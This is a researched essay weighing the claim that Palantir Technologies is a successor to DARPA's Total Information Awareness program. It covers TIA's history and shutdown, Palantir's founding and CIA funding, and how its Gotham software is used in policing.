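# Palantir and the claim that it inherited Total Information Awareness

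## Total Information Awareness and what became of it, 2002–2006

Total Information Awareness (TIA) was a counterterrorism research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm. It started in 2002, and Congress cut off its funding in September 2003. Several writers have since called Palantir Technologies its private-sector successor. Palantir is an American company that makes software for searching and analyzing large stores of data. Its customers include intelligence agencies, the armed forces, police departments and civilian agencies.

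Writers who link Palantir to Total Information Awareness (TIA) make different claims about the connection. Neuburger's *A Palantir Primer* says Palantir was "created to privatize and house" TIA. The journalist Shane Harris made a weaker claim, of influence, in Washingtonian's *Killer App* (2012). He reported that Palantir's founders sought advice from John Poindexter, the retired admiral who had run TIA, and that their approach bore "some striking similarities" to his. Truthdig's *How the Government Outsourced Intelligence to Silicon Valley* claims a resemblance, saying Palantir "effectively plays the role formerly assigned to" TIA.

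The claims that TIA created Palantir, that it influenced Palantir, and that the two merely resemble each other require different evidence. Showing creation would require evidence that money, contracts, staff or code passed from TIA to the company. Showing influence would require only evidence of contact and a borrowed idea. The two could resemble each other even if nobody at Palantir had heard of Poindexter.

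Assessing the claim that Palantir inherited TIA requires an accurate account of TIA, which popular sources often don't give. Cliffipedia's *Palantir Technologies*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, says Palantir was incorporated on May 6, 2003, "when the CIA Total Information Awareness program closed". TIA belonged to DARPA, not the CIA, and was still running in May 2003.

### Poindexter's program

Poindexter had been President Reagan's national security adviser during the Iran-Contra affair, in which officials secretly sold missiles to Iran and passed the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. In 1990 a court convicted him on five counts of deceiving Congress and sentenced him to six months in prison, as InternetNews' *Terrorist Futures Site Sinks Poindexter* recounted. An appeals court overturned the convictions because prosecutors could not prove that the testimony he gave Congress under immunity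 had not helped them.

Poindexter then joined Syntek Technologies, a contractor that worked with DARPA on Genoa, an early-warning project for intelligence analysts. On September 12, 2001, he called Brian Sharkey, a colleague from that work, and the two decided to press DARPA for a full system. Harris's *Two controversial counter-terror programs share parallels* (Government Executive, 2006) reports that on October 15 Poindexter gave DARPA's director, Tony Tether, a presentation titled "A Manhattan Project for Counter-Terrorism", and that Tether agreed to fund the system if Poindexter returned to government to run it. In January 2002 DARPA set up the Information Awareness Office under Poindexter to bring together existing research and start new projects. TIA was the effort to combine this work into one prototype.

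According to Harris in *Washingtonian*, Total Information Awareness aimed to get more out of databases the government already held and to look for clues in private records such as airline reservations, credit-card records, and phone and e-mail logs. In *Overview of the Information Awareness Office* (2002), Poindexter called such records "the transaction space" and argued that terrorists planning an attack must leave signatures there.

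DARPA's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) describes the intended procedure. A "red team" of experienced analysts would imagine attacks on the United States and work out what preparation each would take. They would then identify the transactions this preparation would involve, such as buying plane tickets to scout a target, paying for specialized training, or buying bomb materials. Analysts would search the databases open to them for this pattern of transactions. They would use other tools to trace links from whatever they found, debate competing hypotheses in shared online workspaces, and pass the results to policy staff, who would weigh the options.

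Pattern-based search was central to Total Information Awareness. It means scanning many people's records for a pattern thought to indicate a plot, without starting from a suspect. In link analysis, by contrast, an analyst starts from a known person, event or object and traces its recorded connections to others. DARPA stressed that analysts would look only for patterns tied to predicted attacks, not for anything merely unusual. But the search would still cover just as many people's records, which caused most of the privacy trouble.

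### The components

Four pieces of the research matter for the comparison with Palantir.

Genisys dealt with data integration, which means linking separate databases so that a user can search and analyze them together, with or without copying the records to one place. DARPA wanted analysts to be able to ask complex questions without knowing where the information was stored or how each database organized it. It planned to have "virtually centralized databases with no practical size limit" by late fiscal year 2005.

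Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery (EELD) was older and further along. Its researchers built tools to extract relationships among people, organizations, places and things from ordinary text, such as intelligence messages and news reports. The software would start with people or places already under suspicion and look for connections that matched a scenario of concern. Eventually it would learn to tell real threats from innocent activity that looked similar. EELD therefore combined link analysis with pattern-based search.

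Poindexter described Genoa II as a set of tools to help people reason together, estimate "plausible futures" and draw up options for a decision-maker. The original Genoa had served mainly intelligence analysts, but he intended Genoa II for policy staff as well.

The privacy research had its own budget line, Genisys Privacy Protection. DARPA was studying audit trails, which would record who used the system and how, and access controls, which would determine which records each user could see. It was also studying anonymization, which would hide the names of people and sources unless disclosure was lawful and warranted, and selective revelation, which would show an analyst a little at first and require further permission to see more. DARPA told Congress that TIA's suitability for use would "depend heavily" on whether this research succeeded.

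DARPA's report gives these budgets, in millions of dollars by fiscal year:

| Program | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIA (integration only) | 9.2 | 20.0 | 24.5 |
| Genisys | 7.0 | 7.2 | 8.6 |
| Genisys Privacy Protection | 3.9 | 4.0 | 5.9 |
| EELD | 16.6 | 10.3 | 5.5 |

Published figures for TIA's cost vary more than tenfold, mostly because they use the name for different sets of work. Pentagon officials spoke of $10 million for 2003. The Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs*, a March 2003 report to Congress, traced this figure to the integration work alone and put the total for everything under Poindexter's office at $137.5 million. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, added up the lines in DARPA's report and got a similar total, about $140 million, in its *Review of May 20 Report on Total Information Awareness*.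 Dedicated privacy research made up just under 3 percent of EFF's total.

### Test data and the "virtual" database

DARPA said its TIA tests used only intelligence that the government already held lawfully, or synthetic data about the purchases and trips of imaginary people. But lawfully held intelligence files can contain information about Americans. The Congressional Research Service noted that the test site at Fort Belvoir, an Army base in Virginia, used data about US persons that intelligence agencies could hold under existing rules, and EFF made the same point, citing DARPA's own program directives.

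The working prototype, however, was very different from the plan. DARPA had barely begun testing its search for terrorist patterns in transactions, had used only synthetic data, and had no results to give Congress. The prototype was a classified network on which agencies shared tools and leads. By August 2003 it had 23 connection points and 320 users, according to Government Executive. Investigators at Guantanamo Bay gave interrogation reports to analysts, who used link-analysis tools to find connections among detainees that the interrogators had missed. That account comes from Poindexter's deputy, Robert Popp, who had a stake in the program's success. A comparison between Palantir and TIA therefore depends on whether TIA means the planned search of private records or the network that analysts used.

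DARPA and its critics also disagreed about whether TIA would be a giant database. DARPA said it was "not attempting to create or access a centralized database" of records gathered from public and private sources. The search tools would leave records where they were and extract only what answered a specific query. DARPA considered this a protection, because the risk of misuse would grow if the government took possession of all the records.

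EFF called the point a red herring, arguing that the lack of a single physical database didn't matter if Genisys made scattered databases behave like one "virtual" database. EFF's argument is stronger, partly because DARPA conceded most of it. Elsewhere in the same report, DARPA acknowledged that personal data has a "practical obscurity" while it is scattered, that TIA's tools could remove this obscurity, and that aggregation was one of three main privacy issues. Leaving records in place limits how much data can be stolen or carelessly lost at once. But it does little to stop an authorized user from retrieving records of a person's whole life in one query, and EFF complained that DARPA hardly treated authorized use as a problem.

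### How Congress ended it

TIA had never been secret, but few people outside the technology press noticed it until late 2002, when *New York Times* columnist William Safire attacked the plan and the man in charge. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced an amendment on January 15, 2003, and the Senate passed it by voice vote on January 23, as Nextgov's *Senate votes to block TIA system* (2003) reported. The amendment would cut off research funds unless the administration gave a detailed account of the system's spending, schedule, likely value and effect on privacy. Even then, nobody could deploy the technology without a new act of Congress, according to a statement from Wyden's office. The measure exempted lawful military operations abroad and foreign intelligence work overseas or against non-Americans. It became law on February 20 and gave the administration 90 days to report.

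DARPA delivered the report on May 20 and used it to rename the program Terrorism Information Awareness. The agency said the old name had given some people the impression that the program was meant to build dossiers on US citizens. EFF called the change "purely cosmetic".

Poindexter resigned over a different project, a planned online futures market in which traders could bet on events in the Middle East. The press learned of his office's plan in late July, and a contractor's website had offered the assassination of Yasser Arafat as an example of an event to bet on. The Pentagon dropped the plan within a day of the outcry. Poindexter's resignation letter is dated August 12, and the resignation took effect on August 29. CBS News' *Poindexter Quits Over Betting Flap* quoted the letter, in which he regretted having failed to "reassure the public that we do not intend to spy on them". He added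 that whether to open private records to such searches had always been a decision for Congress and the public. His departure did not satisfy the program's opponents. In *Senators Want Poindexter's Shop Closed* (2003), Senator Byron Dorgan said the issue "wasn't Poindexter" but "preposterous ideas".

House and Senate negotiators on the defense spending bill for fiscal year 2004 ordered that the Information Awareness Office "be terminated immediately" and let DARPA keep only a short list of projects, mainly in language translation, war-gaming and the detection of disease outbreaks. Their explanatory statement appears in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003). The House approved the conference report on September 24 and the Senate on September 25, and the bill became law on September 30, 2003.

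In the section of the law that barred spending on TIA, Congress exempted a program of "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence", which it described only in a classified annex. Agencies could use those tools only in military operations abroad, or in foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against non-US citizens. The ban covered "any successor program" anywhere in the federal government, so an agency that paid a company to continue TIA that year would have had to do so under the classified exception or break the law.

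### The work that moved to the NSA

TIA did have a documented successor inside the government. The Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA) was a research unit at the headquarters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. ARDA already had a similar project, Novel Intelligence from Massive Data (NIMD), and Secrecy News' *TIA Terminated, but NIMD Lives On* (2003) noted in the week of the vote that this project would continue. Senator Daniel Inouye defended the surviving classified programs by saying they kept the civil-liberties safeguards that apply to foreign intelligence.

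More than two years later, Harris's *TIA Lives On* (National Journal, 2006) showed that parts of TIA itself had moved there too. Harris used internal e-mails, contract documents and unnamed intelligence sources to trace two of them. One was the prototype that tied TIA's tools together, which the consulting firm Hicks & Associates had won a $19 million contract to build in late 2002. After the vote, Sharkey, by then an executive at the firm, wrote to subcontractors that "a new sponsor has come forward" and that the work would now be called Basketball. Harris's sources identified the sponsor as ARDA. A Pentagon document from fiscal 2004 described Basketball in exactly the words of the old TIA contract.

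The other was Genoa II, which became Topsail. The defense contractor SAIC, which owned Hicks, received $3.7 million for Topsail as late as October 2005. That February, *Newsweek* had reported that two officials described Topsail as the surviving core of TIA (SourceWatch reproduces the passage).

Supporting the claim of creation for Palantir would require this kind of evidence: the same contractor, the same contract language and a named new sponsor. National Journal identified ARDA, Hicks and SAIC, but not Palantir, as carrying on the work.

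Congress had acted against Total Information Awareness largely out of concern for privacy, but the privacy research was among the work that ended after the move to ARDA. In February 2006 Harris wrote that ARDA might have dropped or scaled back the privacy technology. In June he reported in Government Executive that ARDA had ended the multimillion-dollar privacy effort and abandoned the work on audit logs, but had kept the experimental network running under a new name. As of December 2004, the NSA had at least 15 connection points on that network, more than any other agency.

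Harris acknowledged that he had no document showing that the NSA used TIA tools in its warrantless monitoring of calls and e-mails into and out of the United States, which had become public shortly before. Popp thought it plausible that the agency had, but did not know. One former official recalled that when NSA researchers tried some of the tools on the agency's own data, the programs crashed under the volume. An Air Force spokesman told Harris that Topsail was being canceled for lack of funds. Nobody would say whether Basketball continued, and ARDA was about to move from the NSA to the office of the Director of National Intelligence.

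## Palantir's founding, the Poindexter meeting and the CIA's investment, 2003–2008

Palantir's founders say they took the idea for the company from PayPal, the online payment service that one of them, Peter Thiel, had helped start in 1998. By 2001 PayPal was losing millions of dollars a month to fraud, according to Book Summaries' digest of *The Philosopher in the Valley*, Michael Steinberger's 2025 book about Palantir and its chief executive, Alex Karp. Banks and credit-card companies already had algorithms to detect patterns of theft. But as Harris explained in Washingtonian, the algorithms stopped working once criminals learned what triggered them and changed tactics.

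PayPal's engineers wrote software that flagged suspicious transactions for human investigators, many of them former law-enforcement officers, to judge. A payment within the United States was probably safe, one within Russia was a little more suspicious, and one from the United States to Russia was a red flag. The investigators could then map the connections among suspected criminals. According to Weinberger's New York magazine article *Techie Software Soldier Spy* (2020), reprinted at length in Climateer Investing's *Is Palantir’s Crystal Ball Just Smoke and Mirrors?* (2020), the program was called Igor, after a Russian criminal who taunted PayPal's fraud department.

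Not long after September 11, 2001, Thiel began to think the same approach might work against terrorists, whose networks also move money. He could not recall exactly when he had the idea, according to Steinberger's (2020) *Does Palantir See Too Much?*, a New York Times Magazine profile of Karp. In 2003 Thiel asked three software engineers, two of them from PayPal, to build a prototype.

Another founder, Joe Lonsdale, describes the company's premise more generally in *why we built palantir*. He writes that computers are good at organizing data from thousands of sources and people are better at intuition and judgment, so software should help experts solve hard problems faster instead of automating the work. He dates this thinking to 2003, when he began recruiting. He does not mention TIA, though a founder's promotional essay might well leave it out.

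The PayPal origin does not rest only on the word of the founders, who have an interest in a story that starts in Silicon Valley. Weinberger, whose article is critical of Palantir, also writes that the company adopted its initial technology from PayPal. According to Anthony King, whom Wikipedia's article *Palantir* cites, the FBI noticed Igor's success and asked to use it against financial crime before Thiel proposed the company. That version gives the government a role, but the agency is the FBI, not DARPA, and the software still came from PayPal.

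### The dates

Thiel incorporated Palantir on May 6, 2003, a date Cliffipedia takes from securities filings. TIA was in trouble at the time but still had its funding.

| Date | TIA | Palantir |
|---|---|---|
| February 20, 2003 | Congress makes research funds conditional on a report | |
| May 6, 2003 | Research continues | Thiel incorporates the company |
| May 20, 2003 | DARPA delivers its report and renames the program | |
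| August 29, 2003 | Poindexter leaves the Pentagon | |
| September 30, 2003 | The funding ban becomes law | |
| 2004 | Work on the prototype continues under ARDA | Karp takes charge and the company launches |

Palantir had existed for almost five months when the ban became law, which rules out the simplest form of the claim, that someone set up the company to house TIA after Congress closed it. The program's troubles were public by February, so an insider might have prepared a new home for it in advance, but the insiders whose actions Harris documented took their work to ARDA instead.

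Many sources give 2004 as the founding year, which makes the succession from TIA look simpler than it was. Palantir itself has used that date in a company description on a trade event's page, *showcase participants*. The two dates probably refer to different events, the legal incorporation and the start of operations. Prospect also dates Thiel's recruitment of Karp to 2004. If the later date counts as the founding, Palantir came after TIA's closure, but by then ARDA was already funding the work that Palantir had supposedly been set up to take over.

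### The meeting at Richard Perle's house

Poindexter met Thiel and Karp through Richard Perle, a friend from the Reagan administration who had since chaired the Defense Policy Board, a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon. According to Harris in Washingtonian, Perle called soon after Palantir's launch in 2004 and invited Poindexter to his house to meet the two entrepreneurs from Palo Alto.

Poindexter saw a preliminary version of the software and admired its "absolutely beautiful user interface". He recalled telling the two men that "they had an interesting idea". Karp told Harris that Poindexter was one of many experts the founders consulted early on. Harris does not report that Poindexter joined the company, invested in it or gave it anything from TIA.

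Eight years later, Poindexter gave Weinberger a less flattering account. He still praised the interface, but said the product lacked a "back end" that would sort through the data automatically. People who used it at the time had told him it was "much too manual". He had also suggested that Thiel and Karp partner with one of the companies that had worked on TIA, but they weren't interested. "They were a bunch of young, arrogant guys," he said, who were sure they could do everything themselves. He recalled Thiel's staff telling Thiel that they did not need TIA's work.

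Poindexter's complaint is relevant to the inheritance claim because automatic sorting was an important part of his own program, which used pattern-based search. By his account, the young company had an attractive way for an analyst to explore data but had not built automatic sorting, the part he cared about most, and it turned down help from people who had been working on it. His criticism probably combines the meeting with what he heard later, since users' complaints must date from after the first mockup.

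Poindexter's account also has some credibility because it doesn't flatter him. Congress had closed his program, and he might have enjoyed claiming a successful company as his legacy, but he said its founders had ignored his advice. Still, he was recalling events from about 17 years earlier, and Weinberger's article gave only his side. Palantir declined to comment, citing the quiet period before its stock-market listing.

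Weinberger dates Perle's call to 2003, the year she says Thiel approached Karp about the idea, while Harris places it after the 2004 launch. If the meeting took place before the end of August 2003, Poindexter would have been advising a private company in his own field while still a serving official. Neither writer describes it that way, and Weinberger's reference to what Poindexter "had tried to create at the Pentagon" suggests that he had already left.

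Steinberger's 2025 book apparently gives TIA less prominence. In Book Summaries' summary of the founding chapter, TIA and its closure are part of the background to Thiel's idea. The summary does not mention a meeting, though the book itself may describe one.

Poindexter described the meeting to two journalists, and Karp confirmed that the founders had consulted him, so the evidence of contact is good. There is much less evidence that they borrowed an idea from him. Thiel and Karp sought Poindexter out because their ambitions resembled his, so they knew something of his work, but they already had a concept when they met him and soon had a mockup. Poindexter remembers making one specific proposal, which they rejected.

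### How retellings changed the story

Later accounts of the meeting gave Poindexter a larger part. According to Wikipedia's article *Palantir*, as of March 2026, Thiel and Karp met him in 2004 when he was "a Department of Defense official", and he helped them gather "a legion of advocates from the most influential strata of government". Poindexter had left the department in August 2003.

The Wikipedia article credits this account to Wired, for which Harris also wrote about Palantir in 2012. The phrase about the advocates also appears in Washingtonian, but in that version Palantir assembled them. The advocates Harris names include George Tenet, a former CIA director, and Michael Leiter, a former head of the National Counterterrorism Center. He writes that many of the experts the founders consulted "opened doors" for them. Poindexter may have been one of those who did, but Harris never says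 so, and the Wikipedia article presents the possibility as fact.

LittleSis, a database of connections among powerful people, contains two incompatible versions of events. According to *John M Poindexter and Peter Thiel are/were acquaintances*, Poindexter introduced Thiel to the problem of combining scattered government data, and Thiel then imagined Palantir as the solution. Harris and Weinberger both report the reverse order, with the founders bringing their idea to Poindexter. *John M Poindexter and Alex Karp are/were acquaintances* agrees with the two journalists, saying that Karp and Thiel decided to seek Poindexter out.

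Robert Scheer goes furthest in a book excerpt in Truthdig, calling Palantir a "renamed and repackaged" TIA and describing Poindexter as "casting about to keep his program alive" after Congress closed it. He offers no contract, employee or document to support this. He also writes that the CIA and the NSA first approached Palantir with money in 2004, but a few paragraphs later he says the company struggled without outside investors until someone referred it to the CIA's venture fund. Only the second account matches Harris's reporting.

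### In-Q-Tel's money

The fund was In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that the CIA set up in 1999 and mainly finances. It invests in young companies whose technology might be useful to intelligence agencies, without going through the government's slow purchasing procedures. Its first chief executive, Gilman Louie, had designed computer games, including the Falcon F-16 flight simulator, according to his biography in Stanford's *How The CIA Began Investing In Silicon Valley*.

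Palantir came to In-Q-Tel after ordinary investors had turned it down. Venture-capital firms were looking for the next big consumer website, and few wanted to finance expensive software for large organizations, least of all the government. Karp remembers Michael Moritz, the chairman of Sequoia Capital, doodling through an entire meeting, and an executive at Kleiner Perkins lecturing the founders on why they were bound to fail. By Karp's account in Washingtonian, an investor who had just refused him suggested In-Q-Tel as a group "that does this kind of thing".

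Stephen Cohen, a 22-year-old cofounder, spent eight weeks with a colleague building a prototype to show Louie. Louie was impressed, and told Cohen that if Palantir couldn't help with counterterrorism, its founders had a future in video games. Cohen later said that with a prototype made so quickly, "you've got to focus a lot on using the fireworks" to hide what was missing. This matches Poindexter's memory of a good interface with little underneath.

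Louie's account, summarized in Wikipedia's *Palantir*, differs somewhat. He says Thiel and Karp came to him with some ideas but no clear problem to solve, and after hearing his suggestions they produced a mockup in two weeks. Louie, too, has a reason to remember his role as large, but if he is right, In-Q-Tel helped define the product as well as fund it, and influenced it more than Poindexter did.

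In-Q-Tel's investment was small. Most accounts put it at about $2 million, though Book Summaries gives $1.25 million. Karp told Harris that investors spent nearly $40 million before the company had any revenue, so In-Q-Tel supplied roughly 3 to 5 percent of that. Thiel and his venture fund provided most of the rest, about $30 million by the Wall Street Journal's count. Other investors led rounds of $7.5 million and $10.5 million in 2006. Palantir gave In-Q-Tel no board seat and refused seats to other investors as well.

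### Access to the CIA

Palantir benefited more from In-Q-Tel's introductions than from its money. Thiel could have covered another $2 million, but he could not have arranged for working intelligence analysts to try an unfinished product. Karp has said that this access was the real value of the deal. Weinberger adds that the CIA's backing gave Palantir prestige, which gained it access elsewhere in Washington.

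The analysts tried the software and said what they loved and hated about it, and the engineers went home to change it. Karp estimated that he and Cohen held more than 300 meetings with likely users. Aki Jain, one of the first engineers, told Steinberger that he and Cohen made about 200 trips to Virginia between 2005 and 2009. They brought a new version every two weeks, and the analysts began calling Cohen "Two Weeks".

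These visits could also explain some of Palantir's resemblance to TIA, independently of Poindexter. Analysts wanted to search their own databases and find out what colleagues in other agencies had. A former intelligence official directly involved in the In-Q-Tel investment told Weinberger that the CIA hoped for a way to combine very different data sources, whatever their format. DARPA had been trying to do the same with Genisys, its data-integration project. Palantir and DARPA were working on the same problem for the same customers, so they could be expected to build similar things.

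The agencies also needed to keep people from reading information they were not cleared to see. Harris reports that Palantir's engineers therefore matched each piece of information to a user's clearance, and that this method also recorded what people had read and changed. DARPA had studied both access controls and audit logs as privacy protections for TIA. In Harris's account, Palantir adopted them because of its prospective customers' secrecy rules. Lonsdale gives more credit to the founders' concern for civil liberties, and both motives could easily have played a part.

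Before Palantir made its first sale, the CIA let the company install its software at the agency's counterterrorism center and demonstrate it on some of the center's classified intelligence. An official familiar with the episode told Harris that this was an extraordinary departure from normal security practice. Palantir worked there for several months without pay and convinced the agency that the software could do what the company claimed.

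Even so, Harris writes that Palantir had no government contract and no revenue as it approached mid-2008. That may be slightly too strong. Weinberger interviewed a Marine officer who used Palantir's software while studying at the Naval Postgraduate School in 2006, and she reports that the school was leasing it for $19,000 a year. Sales were tiny in either case. Palantir sold nearly $1.2 million of software through standing federal purchasing schedules in fiscal 2008, then $5.8 million and $7.4 million in the next two years, not counting other kinds of contract. Karp would not name the first agency to sign, but Harris thought it was probably the CIA or a Defense Department group that worked against roadside bombs.

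The passage that Neuburger quotes to argue that Palantir housed TIA relies largely on Palantir's relationship with the CIA. It says that the CIA was Palantir's first client and its earliest funder besides Thiel, and that Palantir's engineers went there every two weeks for guidance. Most of these details are accurate, and they support a claim that the CIA helped shape Palantir's software, but they do not connect the software to TIA, which DARPA ran. The CIA would have had the same reasons to invest in Palantir and test its product even if Poindexter had never returned to the Pentagon.

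### Staff, code and contracts

The people who built Palantir's first product came mostly from PayPal, Stanford and Thiel's businesses. Nathan Gettings had been an engineer at PayPal, and Lonsdale and Cohen had worked at Clarium Capital, Thiel's hedge fund. According to an analysis Weinberger cites, 24 Palantir employees over the years had worked on the Stanford Review, the student newspaper Thiel founded. Palantir later hired many former intelligence officers, but neither Harris nor Weinberger identifies any of them as a veteran of TIA.

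The company was also very small when it supposedly housed a federal program. A former senior intelligence official who visited around 2005 told Weinberger that Palantir was borrowing space from a venture capitalist in Menlo Park. The engineers worked in a carriage house behind the main building and kept sleeping bags under their desks.

TIA's contractors included much larger companies than Palantir. In December 2002, five months before Palantir was founded, the Center for Public Integrity (2002) reported that DARPA had awarded Booz Allen & Hamilton 13 contracts worth more than $23 million and Lockheed Martin 23 contracts worth $27 million. It also named Syntek, Poindexter's former employer, among the companies involved in the program. Firms like these were the most likely to take on TIA's staff and code, and according to Poindexter, Thiel and Karp declined to work with any of them.

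Much of the relevant record is classified, so an unreported transfer remains possible. But Harris was unusually well placed to notice one. He had already traced TIA's prototype to ARDA, and he interviewed both Karp and Poindexter for his article on Palantir. He wrote in it that the NSA had taken over many of TIA's programs, and he named none that had gone to Palantir.

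## How Palantir's software came to be compared with TIA, 2008–2020

Nobody has shown that TIA's staff, code or contracts went to Palantir, so the comparison depends mostly on what the company's software does. Palantir has two main data platforms. The comparison with TIA concerns Gotham, which Palantir built for intelligence, defense and police work. The other platform, Foundry, is for companies and civilian agencies.

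### How Gotham works

Gotham puts a customer's records into a common structure. Each record becomes one or more "objects", which may be entities such as people and vehicles, events such as arrests, or documents. An object has properties, such as a phone number or date of birth, and links to other objects. A traffic stop report, for instance, could become three linked objects: the driver, the car and the stop. An analyst can then search several agencies' records together, even if each agency stores them in a different format.

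The best public account of this in practice is a police user guide that reporters obtained through a public-records request and described in Vice's *Revealed* (2019). The guide came from the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, where local, state and federal agencies pool information, but many of its examples use records from the Los Angeles police and sheriff's departments.

Palantir's guide shows officers how to search for a suspect. The officer must first type a reason for the search, which can be a case number or just the suspect's name. The officer then enters a name, or part of one, and gets matching records from both departments. A chart shows which records share a birth date or license number, and the officer merges those that seem to be about the same person. A wrong merge would attach a stranger's history to the suspect. Finally, a command called SearchAround brings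 up the people, vehicles and events linked to the merged record.

An officer can also start from a license plate and use SearchAround to find people connected with the car. In a separate search of automatic plate-reading cameras, the officer enters a plate, an address, a radius and optionally a date range, and gets photographs of the car with the time and place of each.

Gotham checks each record against the user's clearance, a feature Palantir developed for intelligence agencies, and keeps an audit log. Palantir said on its website, as quoted by Truthdig, that the log could record logins, search queries and views of individual records, depending on what the customer wanted. The plate-reader form asks for a search purpose "for auditing", but an auditor has little to check if an officer enters only a suspect's name.

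An officer can see someone's bank accounts, e-mail addresses and relatives in Gotham only if the agency's databases contain them, so Vice's conclusion that Gotham gives police "nearly omniscient knowledge" of a suspect is true only if the agency has the data. From 2012 to early 2017, police departments in about 300 cities, home to 7.9 million people, could ask the Northern California center to run searches for them, according to Vice's *300 Californian Cities Secretly Have Access to Palantir*. A spokesperson for the center said that "everything we do starts with a subject" who is doing something illegal or apparently illegal.

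However, an analyst can also start with all the records in the system instead of a particular subject. The software's Object Explorer has a button labeled "Explore All Objects", which opens a view of everything. The guide's example contains 1,346,598 people and 1,451,566 vehicles. The analyst has to choose how to filter these records, such as by date, place or type of incident, and can then move from a set of arrests to everyone linked to them.

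### Where Gotham and TIA differ

| | TIA as DARPA planned it | Gotham in use |
|---|---|---|
| Joining databases | Separate databases that work like one | A common structure for a customer's records |
| Link analysis | Included, often starting from suspects | The main method in the police guide |
| Pattern-based search | Central, but with no results by 2003 | Filters in the police guide; predictive lists for some customers |
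| Private records | Travel, purchases and other transactions, where lawful | Whatever the customer can obtain |
| Privacy controls | Access controls, audit logs, anonymization and selective revelation | Access controls and audit logs |
| Who holds the data | The agencies and companies that already had it | The customer |

Palantir's software most closely resembles TIA in data integration and link analysis. Some of the privacy controls are also similar. DARPA planned an "immutable audit capability" for fiscal 2004, and Palantir later advertised "immutable" audit logs. But DARPA also planned selective revelation, which would release records in stages, whereas in the police guide an officer clicks on a search result and sees all the information in it.

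Scheer objected in Truthdig that audit logs leave each agency to police itself. Managers can ignore the log, and if the agency has ordered improper searches, they are more likely to use it against a whistleblower than against themselves. The objection is sound and would have applied equally to TIA's planned logs. Karp told Washingtonian that Palantir's controls were "very hard to circumvent" and that doing so would take a "world-class software team", but Harris wrote in the same article that the NSA had such a team.

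The biggest difference is where a search begins. Suppose 1,000 plotters live among 300 million people, and a pattern-based search detects 99 percent of the plotters and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would find 990 plotters but also flag about 300,000 innocent people, so only about one in 304 people flagged would be a plotter. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 300,000 for half of those flagged to be plotters.

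DARPA knew about this problem and told Congress that only research could determine whether the search could be accurate enough for analysts to handle the results. PayPal's fraud investigators had an easier task than TIA's analysts would have had, because fraud was common and gave them many real cases to learn from.

An analyst who follows links from a known suspect avoids screening 300 million people but can still include bystanders. If everyone has 50 recorded contacts, one step from the suspect reaches 50 people, a second step up to 2,500 more, and a third up to 125,000 more. The sociologist Sarah Brayne, who studied the Los Angeles police from inside for two and a half years, found a woman in their Palantir system who was not suspected of any crime. Her record showed several boyfriends in the same circle of associates. "Anybody who logs into the system can see all these intimate ties,"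 Brayne said in a 2018 Bloomberg article that Neuburger quotes.

### Predictive policing

Some Palantir customers also tried to predict who would commit crimes. In Operation Laser, according to the same Bloomberg article, Los Angeles police fed criminal histories, parole reports and interviews into Gotham to produce a list of "chronic offenders". Patrol officers had orders to stop people on the list as often as possible, using pretexts such as jaywalking. They filled out a card about each encounter, which the department added to the Palantir system. People on the list therefore accumulated more records whether or not they had committed another crime.

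New Orleans had a less visible program, which Ali Winston investigated for The Verge in an article that Type Investigations (2018) also carried. In February 2012 the mayor signed an agreement that gave the city Palantir's software for free. Police analysts used police files to trace the connections of every shooting victim from 2011 through 2013. The files included cards that officers filled out after stopping people, even when they made no arrest. The analysts produced a list of about 3,900 people whom the police considered most likely to shoot someone or be shot.

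Jeff Asher, the analyst who ran the work, said at a Palantir conference in 2014 that "we can identify 30-40% of shooting victims". That would be impressive for a list containing about 1 percent of the city's population, but it does not count the false alarms, the people on the list who had nothing to do with any later shooting. Murders fell for a time, but Nicholas Corsaro, a criminologist who evaluated the wider violence-reduction strategy, found no statistically significant decline in the targeted neighborhoods that coincided with the strategy's start.

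Palantir disputed parts of this account. *New Orleans Program Offers Lessons In Pitfalls Of Predictive Policing* (Stanley, 2018) reports that the company's civil-liberties engineer, Courtney Bowman, told the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) that the program had never used machine learning, statistical models or bulk collection from social media. A 2016 e-mail supports part of this. When a police analyst asked for numerical risk scores, Bowman expressed "serious concerns" and warned that an opaque score would give "the veneer of quantitative certainty". But the police acknowledged having a "risk assessment database", and people could end up in such a database through their associates even if no algorithm scored them.

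The New Orleans method falls between link analysis and pattern-based search. It started with known shootings and followed links, as an ordinary investigation would, but it did so for every shooting at once and produced a list of people to watch. DARPA had planned similar research, called Scalable Social Network Analysis, to distinguish terrorist cells from innocent groups by their patterns of contact.

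Palantir's work came closer still to TIA's purpose in 2016, when Denmark's police and intelligence services signed a seven-year contract with the company for a system to identify potential terrorists using police reports, security-camera video and license-plate readings. Type Investigations cites procurement documents for this, which show what Denmark wanted to buy but not how well the system worked. Because cameras and plate readers record everyone who passes them, the system would have drawn on data about the general public.

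These cases narrow the difference between Palantir and TIA but don't remove it. In the two American cities, police worked mainly from their own files rather than records of the whole population's purchases and travel. Chicago, which some reports list as a Palantir customer, turned down a $3 million package based on the New Orleans work and had its own scoring program.

### Whose data it is

Palantir usually answers such comparisons by saying that it supplies only software. In an undated reply to criticism of its work for immigration authorities, it wrote that "we do not provide surveillance or collection tools" and that it is neither a "data mining" company nor a data broker. It said that customers use its products on information they already have access to, and denied doing independent analysis on their behalf.

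This reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks Palantir keeps a private file on every American. In the police guide, data "stored in Palantir" means data in the customer's installation of the software. But the reply doesn't address the main worry about TIA, which was what officials could learn by combining records, whoever held them.

A customer's "existing access" also extends beyond government files. The Benton Institute's *Palantir Knows Everything About You*, a summary of the 2018 Bloomberg article, lists financial documents, airline reservations, cellphone records and social-media posts among the sources the software searches. These are much the same records that Poindexter wanted to search. New Orleans let Palantir use its police account with LexisNexis, which sells access to millions of public records, addresses and phone numbers. Los Angeles police looked into buying toll-road data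 and delivery records from pizza chains.

In 2010, Palantir staff proposed doing more than the company's reply suggests. They joined two other contractors in a plan to gather information on opponents of the US Chamber of Commerce, with Palantir as "the foundation for all of the data collection, integration, analysis, and production efforts", according to Washingtonian. Hackers exposed the plan before the contractors could carry it out. Karp, who had apparently not known about it, apologized.

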